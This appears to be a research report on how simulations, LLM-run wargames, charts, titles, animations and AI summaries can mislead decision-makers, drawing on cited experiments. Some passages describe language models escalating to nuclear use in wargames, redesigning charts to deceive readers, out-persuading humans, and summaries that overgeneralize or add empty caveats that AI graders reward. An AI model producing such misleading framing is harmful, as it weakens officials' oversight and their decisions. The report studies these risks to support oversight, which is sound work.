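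They did not test an interactive simulation against the narrative version, but they expected the simulation to need more of the user's time and motivation. They also cite research in which some users changed the settings at random. Their reasoning fits Sarma and Kay's finding that a short narrative improved scores much more than free exploration did. If the analyst already knows that the hospital will fill up, three pictures in a fixed order (people arriving, people leaving and the beds filling) would probably be safer than a set of sliders.

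### What sliders cannot reveal

A simulation is "kind" in Hogarth and Soyer's sense only if the model behind it is right. Users can learn what follows from the model's equations, but generally not whether those equations are right.

Two models of the hospital fit today's figures. In the fixed model, 40 patients leave every day. In the proportional model, 8% of the patients leave every day, which is also 40 for today's 500 patients. If admissions are 50 a day, the hospital runs out of beds after 20 days in the fixed model. In the proportional model, discharges increase as the hospital fills, and occupancy levels off at 625 (since 8% of 625 is 50), so the hospital never runs out. The official needs to build a new ward if the fixed model is right, but may not need one if the proportional model is right.

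If she has only the fixed model, she can change admissions and discharges repeatedly without finding out that the number of discharges might depend on the number of patients. Extreme settings might give her a hint. If she sets admissions to 20 a day, the fixed model empties the hospital in 25 days and then keeps discharging 40 patients a day from empty wards. But a model can behave sensibly at every setting and still be wrong, and the analyst might have programmed occupancy to stop at zero, which would remove the clue without correcting the fault.

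Paul Starr, a sociologist who had worked on President Clinton's health plan, described a real case of this problem in The American Prospect (1994). While playing SimCity, a computer game about running a city, he complained that it was biased against neighbourhoods that mix homes and businesses. His daughter replied that this was just how the game worked. A few months earlier, he had criticised an assumption in the model that the Congressional Budget Office was likely to use to estimate the health plan's cost. A colleague told him not to bother, because the office would not change its model and the policy would have to fit it.

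SimCity's designer, Will Wright, told Starr that players gradually discover how the game's model works. But that model may not match how real cities work. In the game, 70% of industrial output leaves the city and 70% of commercial output stays, so a new city, which has few customers of its own, must begin with industry. In the version Starr played, players could change taxes and zoning but not these assumptions. Wright acknowledged that his model would not explain the growth of a city like St Petersburg.

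Starr was much more critical of SimHealth than of SimCity. SimCity is obviously fiction, but SimHealth claimed to show the effects of real proposals for health reform. Players could change some assumptions and choose their own values, but the game put liberty and equality at opposite ends of one scale, and community and efficiency at opposite ends of another. If a player thought that less paperwork would serve both efficiency and the community, no setting could express that view. The problem was how the designers had arranged the sliders, so adding more would not have fixed it.

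Official models can be just as hard to question. When the Congressional Budget Office reported on the Clinton plan, its forecast that the plan would add $70 billion to the federal deficit before reducing it became front-page news. Starr points out that the increase arose partly because the office expected state and local governments to save more, and that the plan would have had almost no net cost if the federal government had recovered those savings. He had worked on the plan, so he had reason to emphasise this. Still, the example shows that written reports can hide a model's structure. A simulation may add a false sense of having checked the model, because someone who has tried 50 settings may feel that she has tested it.

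Starr recommended making each model more transparent and using several, so that nobody trusts one too much. If the official saw both hospital models, she would see at once that the answer depends on how discharges respond to crowding. She could then ask the analyst to compare them with records from an earlier busy period. After ten days with 50 admissions a day, the fixed model gives 600 patients and the proportional model 571, a large enough difference to check. AI makes a second model easy to build, but an AI that has overlooked something once may well overlook it again, so it would be better for someone else to build the second model.

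### Wargames run by language models

A simulation's structure is even harder to check when it has no equations. In a wargame, players act as the sides in a conflict, and an umpire decides the results of their moves. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presented an early system in which AI, people or a mix of both could carry out every stage of a text-based game. When a language model is the umpire, the most important rules may be whatever it writes during that run.

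CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that conventional wargames are expensive and tie players to one starting scenario. If a game begins with China committed to war and the United States badly prepared, for example, China always wins, and the players draw the wrong lessons. A language model could write many different openings at little cost and play an opponent when no expert is available. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, evaluated an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Wolfe observes that researchers have focused much more on AI as an adviser than on whether it can behave like a realistic and coherent adversary.

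*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for using language models in open-ended wargames and calls for research on their safety. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that AI is not ready for strategic conflicts. It accepts that the models are attractive because they can play the sides, write alternative scenarios, rule on ambiguous actions and summarise the lessons, but warns that the model's text determines both what a side attempts and what then happens in the game. It argues that nobody should use such a game to inform planning, military doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

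Matlin names five ways these games can fail. The invented examples below illustrate a plausible reading of each, using a game about a dispute over a shipping lane.

| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision laundering | A minister who has already decided on a blockade presents the game as independent support for it |
| Adjudication opacity | The umpire rules that the blockade fails, and nobody can find out why |
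| Role collapse | The model playing the hostile government begins to reason like a helpful assistant, or like its opponent |
| Escalation through adjudication | Neither side attacks, but the umpire describes an ambiguous patrol as an attack |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No run includes the unusual move that a real opponent would make |

Some of these problems also occur in games run by people. Human umpires make rulings they can't fully explain, and human designers choose the loaded opening stories that CSIS criticises. But players can question a human umpire, and they usually have a human opponent who disagrees. If one language model plays both sides and also makes the rulings, the same blind spot can affect the whole game. It can also recur across a thousand games, and the results would look like independent evidence.

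Recent experiments suggest that a game's design can determine its result. In simulations by Payne, language models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson reported in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that their models took the available ways out of a crisis, but used nuclear weapons once the researchers changed the game's objectives. They ran only three cases a few times each, so they could not rule out that the models' own tendencies also mattered. Still, an official who saw only one version of the game could conclude that such a crisis would probably end peacefully or that it would probably end in nuclear war, depending on which version it was.

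The results also vary when the design stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which the models' decisions changed when researchers reworded the instructions for a crisis simulation or just ran it again. An official who watches a single game therefore sees one outcome from an unknown range, like someone who runs the example plan once. Running the game hundreds of times would show how often the model reaches each ending, but not how often real governments would.

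Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflicts. Comparisons with people support their caution. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their responses when the scenario changed. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would compare.

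Matlin concludes that the proper use of open-ended wargames at present is to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. A ministry considering an AI adviser could put it through many invented crises and look for bad advice. A bad recommendation would be a useful warning even if the crisis was unrealistic, but a series of good ones would not amount to a safety case.

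## Experiments on how presentations mislead through framing

Someone who presents an analysis can change the conclusion people draw from it without changing the analysis itself. The presenter chooses which facts to include and emphasise, as well as the scale, the wording and the starting settings. These choices are called framing, and they can mislead even if every number is correct and nobody meant any harm. Misleading framing is harder to catch than an ordinary error because an official who checks the figures against the source will find that they match.

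### Scales that exaggerate

Suppose two suppliers offer to run the agency's new payment system, A for 50 million a year and B for 52 million. Both charts below show these prices.

```
Axis starts at 0
A #########################   50
B ##########################  52

Axis starts at 49
A ########                    50
B ########################    52
```

B costs 4% more than A. B's bar is 4% longer than A's in the first chart but three times as long in the second, because the second chart's axis starts at 49 million and its bars show only the part of each price above that. If the axis starts at *t* million, the ratio of the bars is (52 − *t*)/(50 − *t*).

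| Axis starts at | Length of A's bar | Length of B's bar | Visual ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 49 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The designer can therefore make the difference look almost as large as she likes, and a reader who looks only at the bars will think B is a terrible offer.

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) tested four charts with common distortions. Some distortions exaggerated the message and others reversed it, for instance by inverting an axis so that a rise looked like a fall. According to Ezera's (2016) summary for the chart-software company Infogram, 330 people took part and the distortions led to major misinterpretations.

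Education gives limited protection against misleading graphs. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that shortened axes misled PhD students in both the humanities and quantitative fields. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant when nobody had warned them about such axes.

Language models can make misleading charts on request. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) had models redesign bar and line charts to mislead readers without changing the data, then tested 48 people in two groups. Both groups did about equally well on an initial set of sound charts. The group that continued with sound charts then answered 88.3% of questions correctly, while the group that switched to misleading charts answered 71.9% correctly and so made more than twice as many mistakes. Because the researchers told the models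 to mislead, the experiment shows how much such charts can reduce accuracy but not how often a model would produce one in response to an ordinary request.

An axis that starts at zero can also mislead, by hiding a change that matters. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020) discuss such cases, including changes in temperature, in *Truncating the Y-Axis*. On a bar chart in Celsius that starts at zero, the bar for a patient with a fever of 39 degrees is only 5% taller than the bar for a healthy person at 37. If the agency can spend at most 51 million a year on the payment system, the most important fact about the two offers is that it can't afford B, and the full-axis chart hides this. A line across the chart at 51 million would show it at any scale, and so would the sentence "B is 1 million a year over budget."

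### Titles that pick a side

*Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2018) used two charts that each supported two opposite messages. One showed that inflation-adjusted US military spending had tended to rise over 50 years but had fallen as a share of the economy. The other showed that the United States had accepted more Syrian refugees than most of the countries listed, but the fewest in proportion to its population. The researchers gave each chart a title that was true but mentioned only one of its two messages.

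The 104 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, saw both charts and answered factual questions about them. They then wrote down each chart's main message from memory. About half of these messages (101) favoured one side, and 77 of those favoured the same side as the title. Yet when participants saw the charts again, at least 80% called the information neutral, often because they thought that statistics cannot be biased. A third could not remember either title, although many of them had just given a title's message as the chart's main message.

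*Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019) tested titles that fit their charts less well than those in the same researchers' earlier work. In one group, 100 people saw charts that emphasised the measure the title left out and printed the title's measure faintly. Another 100 saw charts that left out the title's measure altogether, such as a chart showing spending only in dollars under a title about spending falling as a share of the economy.

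| Chart | Recalled only the topic | Recalled the title's message | Recalled the chart's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title's measure is faint | 105 | 68 | 27 |
| Title's measure is missing | 93 | 64 | 41 |

More people remembered the title's message than the chart's, even when nothing in the chart supported the title. In that condition, 60% of responses said the title was appropriate. Neither education nor scores on the factual questions significantly predicted whether someone noticed a bias.

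Participants could read the charts reasonably well, answering 74% of the factual questions correctly in the first group and 89% in the second, where the charts were simpler. The titles seem to have influenced what people took to be the main message more than whether they could find a number. An office that tests its briefings should therefore also ask readers to write down the main message in their own words.

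These experiments don't show that a title can change someone's mind about a policy. In the 2018 study, the titles had no significant effect on people's views about refugees or military spending. But most Americans already had opinions on those subjects, and the researchers suggest that views might change more on less controversial topics. Titles might therefore have more effect on officials reading about a new payment system, since few of them have firm opinions beforehand.

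*Quick-View Takeaways* describes an experiment in which people glanced at line charts from two American newspapers, with neutral, statistical or emotional titles. Its companion, *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?* (2026), reports that titles may influence which pattern people see, but that a striking shape can guide them even when the title tells them little. This is consistent with the 2019 experiment, in which 28% of people noticed some bias when the military chart showed only one line, compared with 13% when it showed both.

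According to Georgia Tech, Cindy Xiong, Chase Stokes and Marti Hearst found that people often reach the conclusions that a chart's title and annotations suggest. For the example plan, a chart of ten icons with one in red could have the title "Plan saves 20 million in nine cases out of ten" or "Plan could lose 100 million." Depending on the title, a decision-maker might remember the plan as safe or dangerous, even though she would have seen all the numbers in either case.

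### Animations that settle an open question

Kassin and Dunn (1997) gave mock jurors a case in which someone had died after either falling or jumping from a roof. According to The Psychologist, the physical evidence was the distance between the body and the building. In some versions this was 5 to 10 feet, which suggests a fall, and in others 20 to 25 feet, which suggests a jump. Some jurors also saw a computer animation of the event. An animation that matched the distance helped jurors reach the conclusion the evidence supported, but one that contradicted the distance led them away from it.

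In a later experiment, 238 undergraduates read a trial transcript and heard the defendant's account of events, either alone, with a still picture, or with an animation. The animation multiplied the odds of an acquittal by about five, whether or not the account fitted the other evidence. For example, if 30% of jurors would have acquitted without the animation, this effect would raise the figure to 69%.

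Animations can also make people too sure of what they have seen. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Neal Roese and colleagues found that animated reconstructions made people more punitive and strengthened their feeling that they had known all along what would happen. If an animation is used to review a failed project, viewers may therefore blame the staff for not foreseeing something that was hard to foresee at the time.

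This may be partly because an animation has to show something definite. A witness can say "he fell or jumped, and we don't know which", but an animator has to draw one or the other. Similarly, the writer of a briefing on the payment system can say that nobody knows whether the first week's payments will arrive on time, but an animation of that week has to show them arriving early, late or on time. The viewer cannot tell which details came from the analysis and which the software added to complete the picture.

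The jurors could compare the animation with the distance from the building. An official judging a plan has no such evidence, because the outcome lies in the future, and would have to rely on records of similar projects. If an office uses an animation, it would be sensible to show the bad case too, at the same length and in the same detail.

### Starting settings and slider ranges

An interactive tool may still frame an analysis even though the user can change what it shows. Someone has to choose where each slider starts, and people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, a tendency called anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those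 who had seen a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

A slider's starting position looks much more relevant than a wheel, because users may reasonably take it as the analyst's best estimate. Suppose a simulation of the example plan has a slider for *p*, the chance of the bad case. The average result in millions is 20 − 120*p*.

| Chance of the loss | Average result |
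| --- | --- |
| 5% | Gain of 14 million |
| 10% | Gain of 8 million |
| 15% | Gain of 2 million |
| 20% | Loss of 4 million |

An official who thinks the starting value of 5% is too optimistic might move the slider to 8% and see an average gain of 10.4 million. If the slider had started at 20%, she might have stopped at 15% and seen a gain of only 2 million. Either way, she would have chosen the final number herself, so she might trust it more than a number in a memo.

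The range of a slider can mislead in the same way as a shortened axis. If this one covers chances of loss from 0 to 15%, every setting shows an average gain, and an official who tries them all may conclude that the plan is worthwhile whatever the risk. But the plan makes an average loss once the chance of loss passes one in six, or about 17%. The designer may have had a good reason to stop at 15%, but the official cannot see the results above that point.

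Users can also frame the data themselves. Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, point out that tools for exploring data let people choose the dates, axes and comparisons. Someone can easily pick a misleading view by accident, believe it and send it to colleagues. For example, an official might try 30 views of a project and bring the most striking one to a meeting without realising that she chose it because it was unusual.

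### Whether graphics persuade by themselves

In all these experiments, the presentation changed what people believed the facts were or which facts they noticed. The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that a graphic persuades people merely by being there. Tal and Wansink reported that even a trivial graph made an advertisement more persuasive, but Kong and colleagues note that Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications and found a small benefit for comprehension and no effect on persuasion. Pictures of brains once seemed to make claims about psychology more convincing, but Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated that experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect.

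*Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024) found that realistic design made little difference in three survey experiments about international crises. Two experiments used a sample of 1,511 Americans, and the third used a sample of 1,793. Some participants read plain text, while others saw the same information as a mock presidential tweet, leaked intelligence report or newspaper article.

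The format had little effect on people's opinions or on how well they remembered the details. In the first experiment, people who saw the tweet were more likely to support the president's handling of the crisis, but the researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment. People consistently doubted the authenticity of the fake intelligence report more than that of the plain text. These graphics were pictures of text, so the results apply more to polished layouts than to charts or simulations.

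Nadib and colleagues, however, cite research in which charts were more persuasive than text summaries with equivalent content. The courtroom animations also had large effects, but they added a specific version of events, so their influence may not have come from the format alone. For someone reviewing an AI's presentation, what the graphic emphasises or leaves out probably matters most, and attractive graphics are not in themselves a reason for suspicion.

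### Prose frames too

The slanted titles in Kong and colleagues' experiments were themselves text, so replacing the charts with text would not have removed the slant. A memo about the two suppliers could say that B costs "4% more", "2 million more every year" or "20 million more over the ten-year contract". All three are true, and a writer who favours B will naturally choose the first.

AI systems are also very good at making arguments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An official who asks for a memo instead of a simulation could therefore still be swayed by how the AI argues its case.

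Exaggeration is easier to spot in prose than in a chart. To give the same impression as the shortened bars, a writer would have to say that B costs three times as much as A, which is false, and anyone with the two prices could correct it. A chart can give that impression with accurate labels, so a fact-checker has no false statement to find. Omissions, however, are as easy to make in prose as in a chart and as hard to notice, because a reader who doesn't know about the rare loss won't realise that it has been left out.

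### Warnings and corrections

The simplest remedy, telling people that a chart might mislead them, works less well than one would hope. Correll and colleagues tested several chart designs, including some with explicit visual signs that the axis did not start at zero, and differences still looked larger than on an axis that started at zero. People may understand the sign and still be influenced by the size of the bars.

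*Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, by Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, but showing an accurate version of the chart helped most. For the two suppliers, this would mean printing the chart with the full axis next to the one with the shortened axis, which an AI can do in seconds.

A correction only helps if someone notices that the original is misleading, and it may come too late. Nadib and colleagues review evidence that people often keep relying on their first impression even after a clear correction. An office would do better to include the second chart in its standard template than to wait for a complaint.

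### Adding comparisons

Nadib and colleagues tested a remedy built into the chart from the start. They showed 487 people a chart of one country's COVID-19 cases or one company's share price. The caption called the country's pandemic response one of the most effective, or the company one of the best investments, although every country and company was slightly worse than average. Some charts showed only that country or company, while others added five grey lines for comparison.

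The lines modestly reduced people's error in judging where the country or company ranked on a scale from 0 to 100, by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.3 points for shares. Lines chosen to represent the whole range of the data, for example companies near the bottom, middle and top, reduced this error most.

The researchers also had ChatGPT choose countries or companies similar to the one in the chart. For COVID-19, people who saw the similar countries judged the ranking less accurately than people who saw no comparison, even though they found the chart more trustworthy. Similar countries may all have done badly, which would make an ordinary result look good. Participants still chose this kind of comparison as the most useful about as often as they chose lines that represented the whole range.

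An official could run into the same problem if an AI compared her agency's plan with those of "similar agencies". If those agencies had all gone far over budget, an expected overrun of 30% would look like a success. She could also ask for the full range of past projects and the rule the AI used to choose its comparisons.

All types of comparison lines also raised trust in the charts by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and randomly chosen lines raised it about as much as carefully chosen ones. The added trust may not be an improvement, since every chart had a misleading caption. The similar effect of random lines suggests that people take context as a sign of honesty without being able to tell whether it is well chosen.

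### Alternative titles and independent presentations

Slanted titles need a different remedy, because nothing is wrong with the chart. Kong and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a display could hide its title for five or ten seconds, ask viewers to write their own, or show several titles written by other people. They did not test these ideas, but an office could try the second for free. If the official writes "this plan is safe" under a chart of the example plan, her briefer will know at once that she has missed the loss.

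Asking for a neutral title may not be enough. In another part of the 2018 study, 111 people each wrote a neutral title for each of the two charts. Of the 222 titles, only 7 mentioned both measures, and 20 described a trend, such as a fall in military spending, which often depends on the measure chosen. Most of the others only named the topic, which avoids a slant but does not help a busy reader find the main message. It would be more useful to ask for the strongest fact on each side, as in "Usually saves 20 million, but loses 100 million one time in ten."

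A second presentation by someone who has not seen the first could reveal what the first left out. If each author has a 30% chance of leaving the loss out of the summary, and they choose independently, the chance that both leave it out is 9%. If the same AI writes both, that chance could be close to 30%, so the second author should be a person or a different model. That author should start from the analysis, because a summary of the first presentation would already contain its framing.

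Comparing two presentations of the same analysis doesn't protect the official from a fault in the analysis. It also takes more of her time, and if they disagree, she has to work out why. She could save some of that time by having an assistant list the facts that appear in only one version.

### Training people and using AI checkers

In one experiment, researchers showed people a few dozen misleading bar charts and explained what was wrong with each, which helped them avoid being fooled by similar charts later. The success of this short training doesn't show that the same people would notice a slanted title or a slider whose range favours one conclusion, since these can look completely normal.

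AI can check many more charts than a person can, but the published tests are not very encouraging. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) analysed over 16,000 answers from AI models about 1,600 original and misleading charts, and found that even advanced models were often misled when the question didn't warn them about the design. An official who asks a model to explain a misleading chart could therefore get the same wrong message in words and take it as confirmation.

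Models told to look for faults can report ones that are not there. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) gave three models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. On the corrected charts alone, Claude 4.5 reported 250 nonexistent faults, GPT-5.2 reported 418 and Gemini 3 reported 625. That is between 0.9 and 2.2 false warnings per chart, enough to make most people stop reading them. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. An office can test its checker on 20 charts that a statistician has approved and 20 that she has deliberately spoiled, counting both the faults it misses and the false ones it reports.

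## Human-factors research on condensing information

An official with half an hour can read 15 pages at two minutes a page. If the AI's analysis of a plan is 400 pages long, someone has to cut it to about 4% of its length before she sees it. Condensing, which some researchers call information compression, means reducing an analysis to fewer words, numbers or marks. Every format requires it, including a simulation, which has only a selection of the possible sliders and outputs. Condensing limits oversight, because the official can question a risk only if something in the short version leads her to it.

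### Why the important facts are hard to pick out

Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, tried to explain why each new wave of technology had made data overload worse. They argued that a fact's importance depends on its context, meaning how it relates to other facts and to what the reader wants and expects. For example, "The supplier has 11 engineers" is trivial until the reader learns that the work needs 15. A filter that scores facts one at a time would discard it.

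Woods and colleagues conclude that a solution has to organise data before selecting from them. They want designers to lay data out to show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in a particular field. People can then find the relevant part themselves, which they are generally good at.

This argument predates language models, which can read all 400 pages and may well detect that the supplier is four engineers short, so it is weaker against an AI summary than against a keyword filter. But a model still has to predict what the official cares about. If her last project ended in a scandal over late payments, she will want different facts from a colleague whose budget is already overspent. She can make that prediction easier by telling the AI her main worries before it writes the summary.

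### Linking a plan's purpose to its details

The engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a way to organise such information, the abstraction hierarchy. It describes one system at several levels, usually five, from its purpose down to its physical details. Moving down a level answers "how?" and moving up answers "why?". For the agency's new payment system, the levels might look like this:

| Level | The payment system |
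| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Pay everyone on time, at a lower cost |
| What has to balance | Money paid out = money owed |
| General functions | Keep records, check claims, send payments |
| People and equipment | Clerks, terminals, the supplier's software |
| Physical details | Which records list closed accounts, which offices have terminals |

Suppose the plan loses 100 million if the system pays people who are no longer owed anything. An official who sees only the top level learns that the plan could lose 100 million but cannot question the figure. If she sees only the bottom level, she has a list of closed accounts and no reason to think it important. If she can move between levels, she can trace the loss to wrong payments, then to bad records, and then ask whether the audit covers closed accounts.

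Kim Vicente and Rasmussen used the hierarchy as the basis for ecological interface design, a method for designing control screens. According to *Designing for Adaptation*, the method is meant to help workers cope with situations that are new to them. The screen shows both physical and functional information, in a form that lets experienced workers see a problem instead of reasoning it out. For instance, a single diagram could show the water entering a tank, the water leaving it and the water level. If more water enters than leaves but the level doesn't rise, the operator can see there must be a leak or a faulty gauge.

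*Ecological Interface Design* (Bennett and Flach, 2019) reviewed more than 30 years of research and found that ecological interfaces had significantly improved performance where physical laws govern the system, as in process control. It also found that researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information.

A public plan mixes the two. Money and records have to balance much as water does, but no physical law guarantees that the supplier will keep its promises. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a display of the plan's cash flows than to one of its politics. Even for cash flows, its relevance is limited because the people studied had experience of the system they controlled, whereas an official may see a plan only once. *Designing for Adaptation* also notes that these studies put realistic conditions ahead of experimental control.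 That makes the results easier to apply to real control rooms, but harder to attribute to the hierarchy rather than to other features of the new screens.

### Four short versions of one plan

An AI could condense the example plan to any of the following:

- the expected value, or average result: a gain of 8 million
- the most likely outcome: a saving of 20 million
- one animated run, which has a 90% chance of ending in the saving
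- the full distribution: every possible result with its probability, here a 90% chance of saving 20 million and a 10% chance of losing 100 million

Each version is accurate, but they differ greatly in which questions they can answer.

| Question | Expected value | Most likely outcome | One animated run | Full distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will probably happen? | No, since a gain of 8 million never occurs | Yes | Not reliably, since the run may be unusual | Yes |
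| What would many such plans gain on average? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How large is the worst loss? | No | No | Only if the run ends in the loss | Yes |
| How likely is a loss? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What if a loss is twice as likely? | No | No | No | Yes, the average becomes a loss of 4 million |
| How would the loss come about? | No | No | Only if the run shows the loss and its cause | No |

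This plan has the same expected value as one that is certain to gain 8 million, or one that is equally likely to gain 30 million or lose 14 million. An agency that would go bankrupt if it lost 50 million could survive either of those plans, but not the bad case of this one.

Most likely outcomes are particularly dangerous when someone adds them up. Suppose ten agencies each adopt a plan like this one, with independent risks, and each correctly reports its most likely result to the ministry. The ministry adds up the ten results and expects to save 200 million. The average total is only 80 million, and the chance that all ten plans succeed is 35%.

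For this plan, the full distribution takes one sentence, so it doesn't need condensing. A real plan may have thousands of possible results, so someone has to choose a few to report, such as the average, the middle result and a bad case with its probability. Even the full distribution leaves out the cause of the loss, which the official needs to know if she wants to prevent it. A briefing can add the cause in a few words: "The loss happens if the system pays closed accounts."

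### The Columbia slides

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. During the flight, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results to NASA on slides. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the engineers' slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information.

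The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". It referred to Crater, a computer model that had predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than tests produced. A manager could easily take this to mean that the tiles were probably safe. But the last lines of the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The piece that hit Columbia was thus 640 times larger than anything in the test data (later analysis reduced this to 400), so the model's overestimates in tests were very weak evidence about the damage from this strike.

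Tufte pointed out that the slide divided 11 simple sentences among six levels of headings and bullet points. It used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board. He suggested retitling it "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models."

The board agreed that a senior manager might read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers, and had repeatedly received slides when it expected reports. "Serious analysis requires serious tools," Tufte (2003) commented in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*.

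The main objection to blaming the slide is that the managers were not looking for bad news, and much of the evidence for this is in the board's own report. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The slide can't have caused that refusal, because the engineers did their analysis without the images.

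NASA cut the 40-minute damage briefing to a three-minute item for the team managing the mission. Recordings show that team's leader rushing to conclude that the strike was not a safety issue. E-mails from other engineers expressing concern never reached the team. In its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the board gave such organisational causes as much weight as the physical cause.

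This objection is strong. The same managers might not have read a well-written technical paper. Even a clear version of this slide would have been about tiles, and the fatal hole was in the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Still, the format may have made it easier for the managers to dismiss the danger. If the title had included the fact that the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, that fact might have survived the cut to three minutes, and it would have been a good reason to order the images. We can't tell from one accident whether it would have changed the decision.

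The case does not favour simulations over slides either. The engineers already had a computer model, and they used it far outside the range of its tests. If managers had been able to enter the size of the foam, the model might have returned a precise-looking answer for 1,920 cubic inches, unless someone had programmed it to display a warning. In any format, decision-makers need to know how far the present case is from the cases the analyst tested.

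### What AI summaries leave out

AI models can now do the condensing that NASA's engineers did by hand. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to check whether the summaries' conclusions were broader. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping a quantity or a limit on who was studied, stating a past result as a present fact, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

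For instance, one abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, among young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the 26-week period.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. Such conclusions were more common in the models' summaries of the same abstracts, and most models drew them even more often when instructed not to introduce inaccuracies.

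| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

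Some of these changes may be harmless. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they counted even a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim. An official deciding what to do next year needs someone to generalise from past results, but she also needs to see where the evidence stops and the generalising begins. She can't see this in a summary that omits the 26 weeks.

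Companies have since replaced all the models in that study. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5 still preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. More recent models can make the opposite mistake. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examined research paragraphs rewritten by models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found qualifications that had no basis in the original. Removing only these qualifications shortened 144 rewrites by 17 to 23%.

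AI reviewers nevertheless preferred the padded versions, by an average of 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. An office that has one AI write its briefings and another grade them could therefore reward empty caveats. This would weaken oversight, because an official who reads a dozen routine warnings may ignore the one about losing 100 million.

A fluent summary can also leave out too much. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, although they were shorter. The GPT and Claude summaries scored higher for coherence. Newer models may have closed the gap in content, but an official still can't use a summary's fluency to judge what it has left out.

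### When a summary changes the decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether condensing a document changes the decision a reader would make from it. They used GPT-5.4 mini to cut about 600 documents from large American companies to between 4 and 5% of their length. Half the documents were sections of quarterly filings and half were transcripts of calls with investors. Two other AI models then read either the full text or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

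| Method | Judgement changed, filings | Judgement changed, calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary told to keep the context of each point | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Best of two models' summaries, chosen by checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

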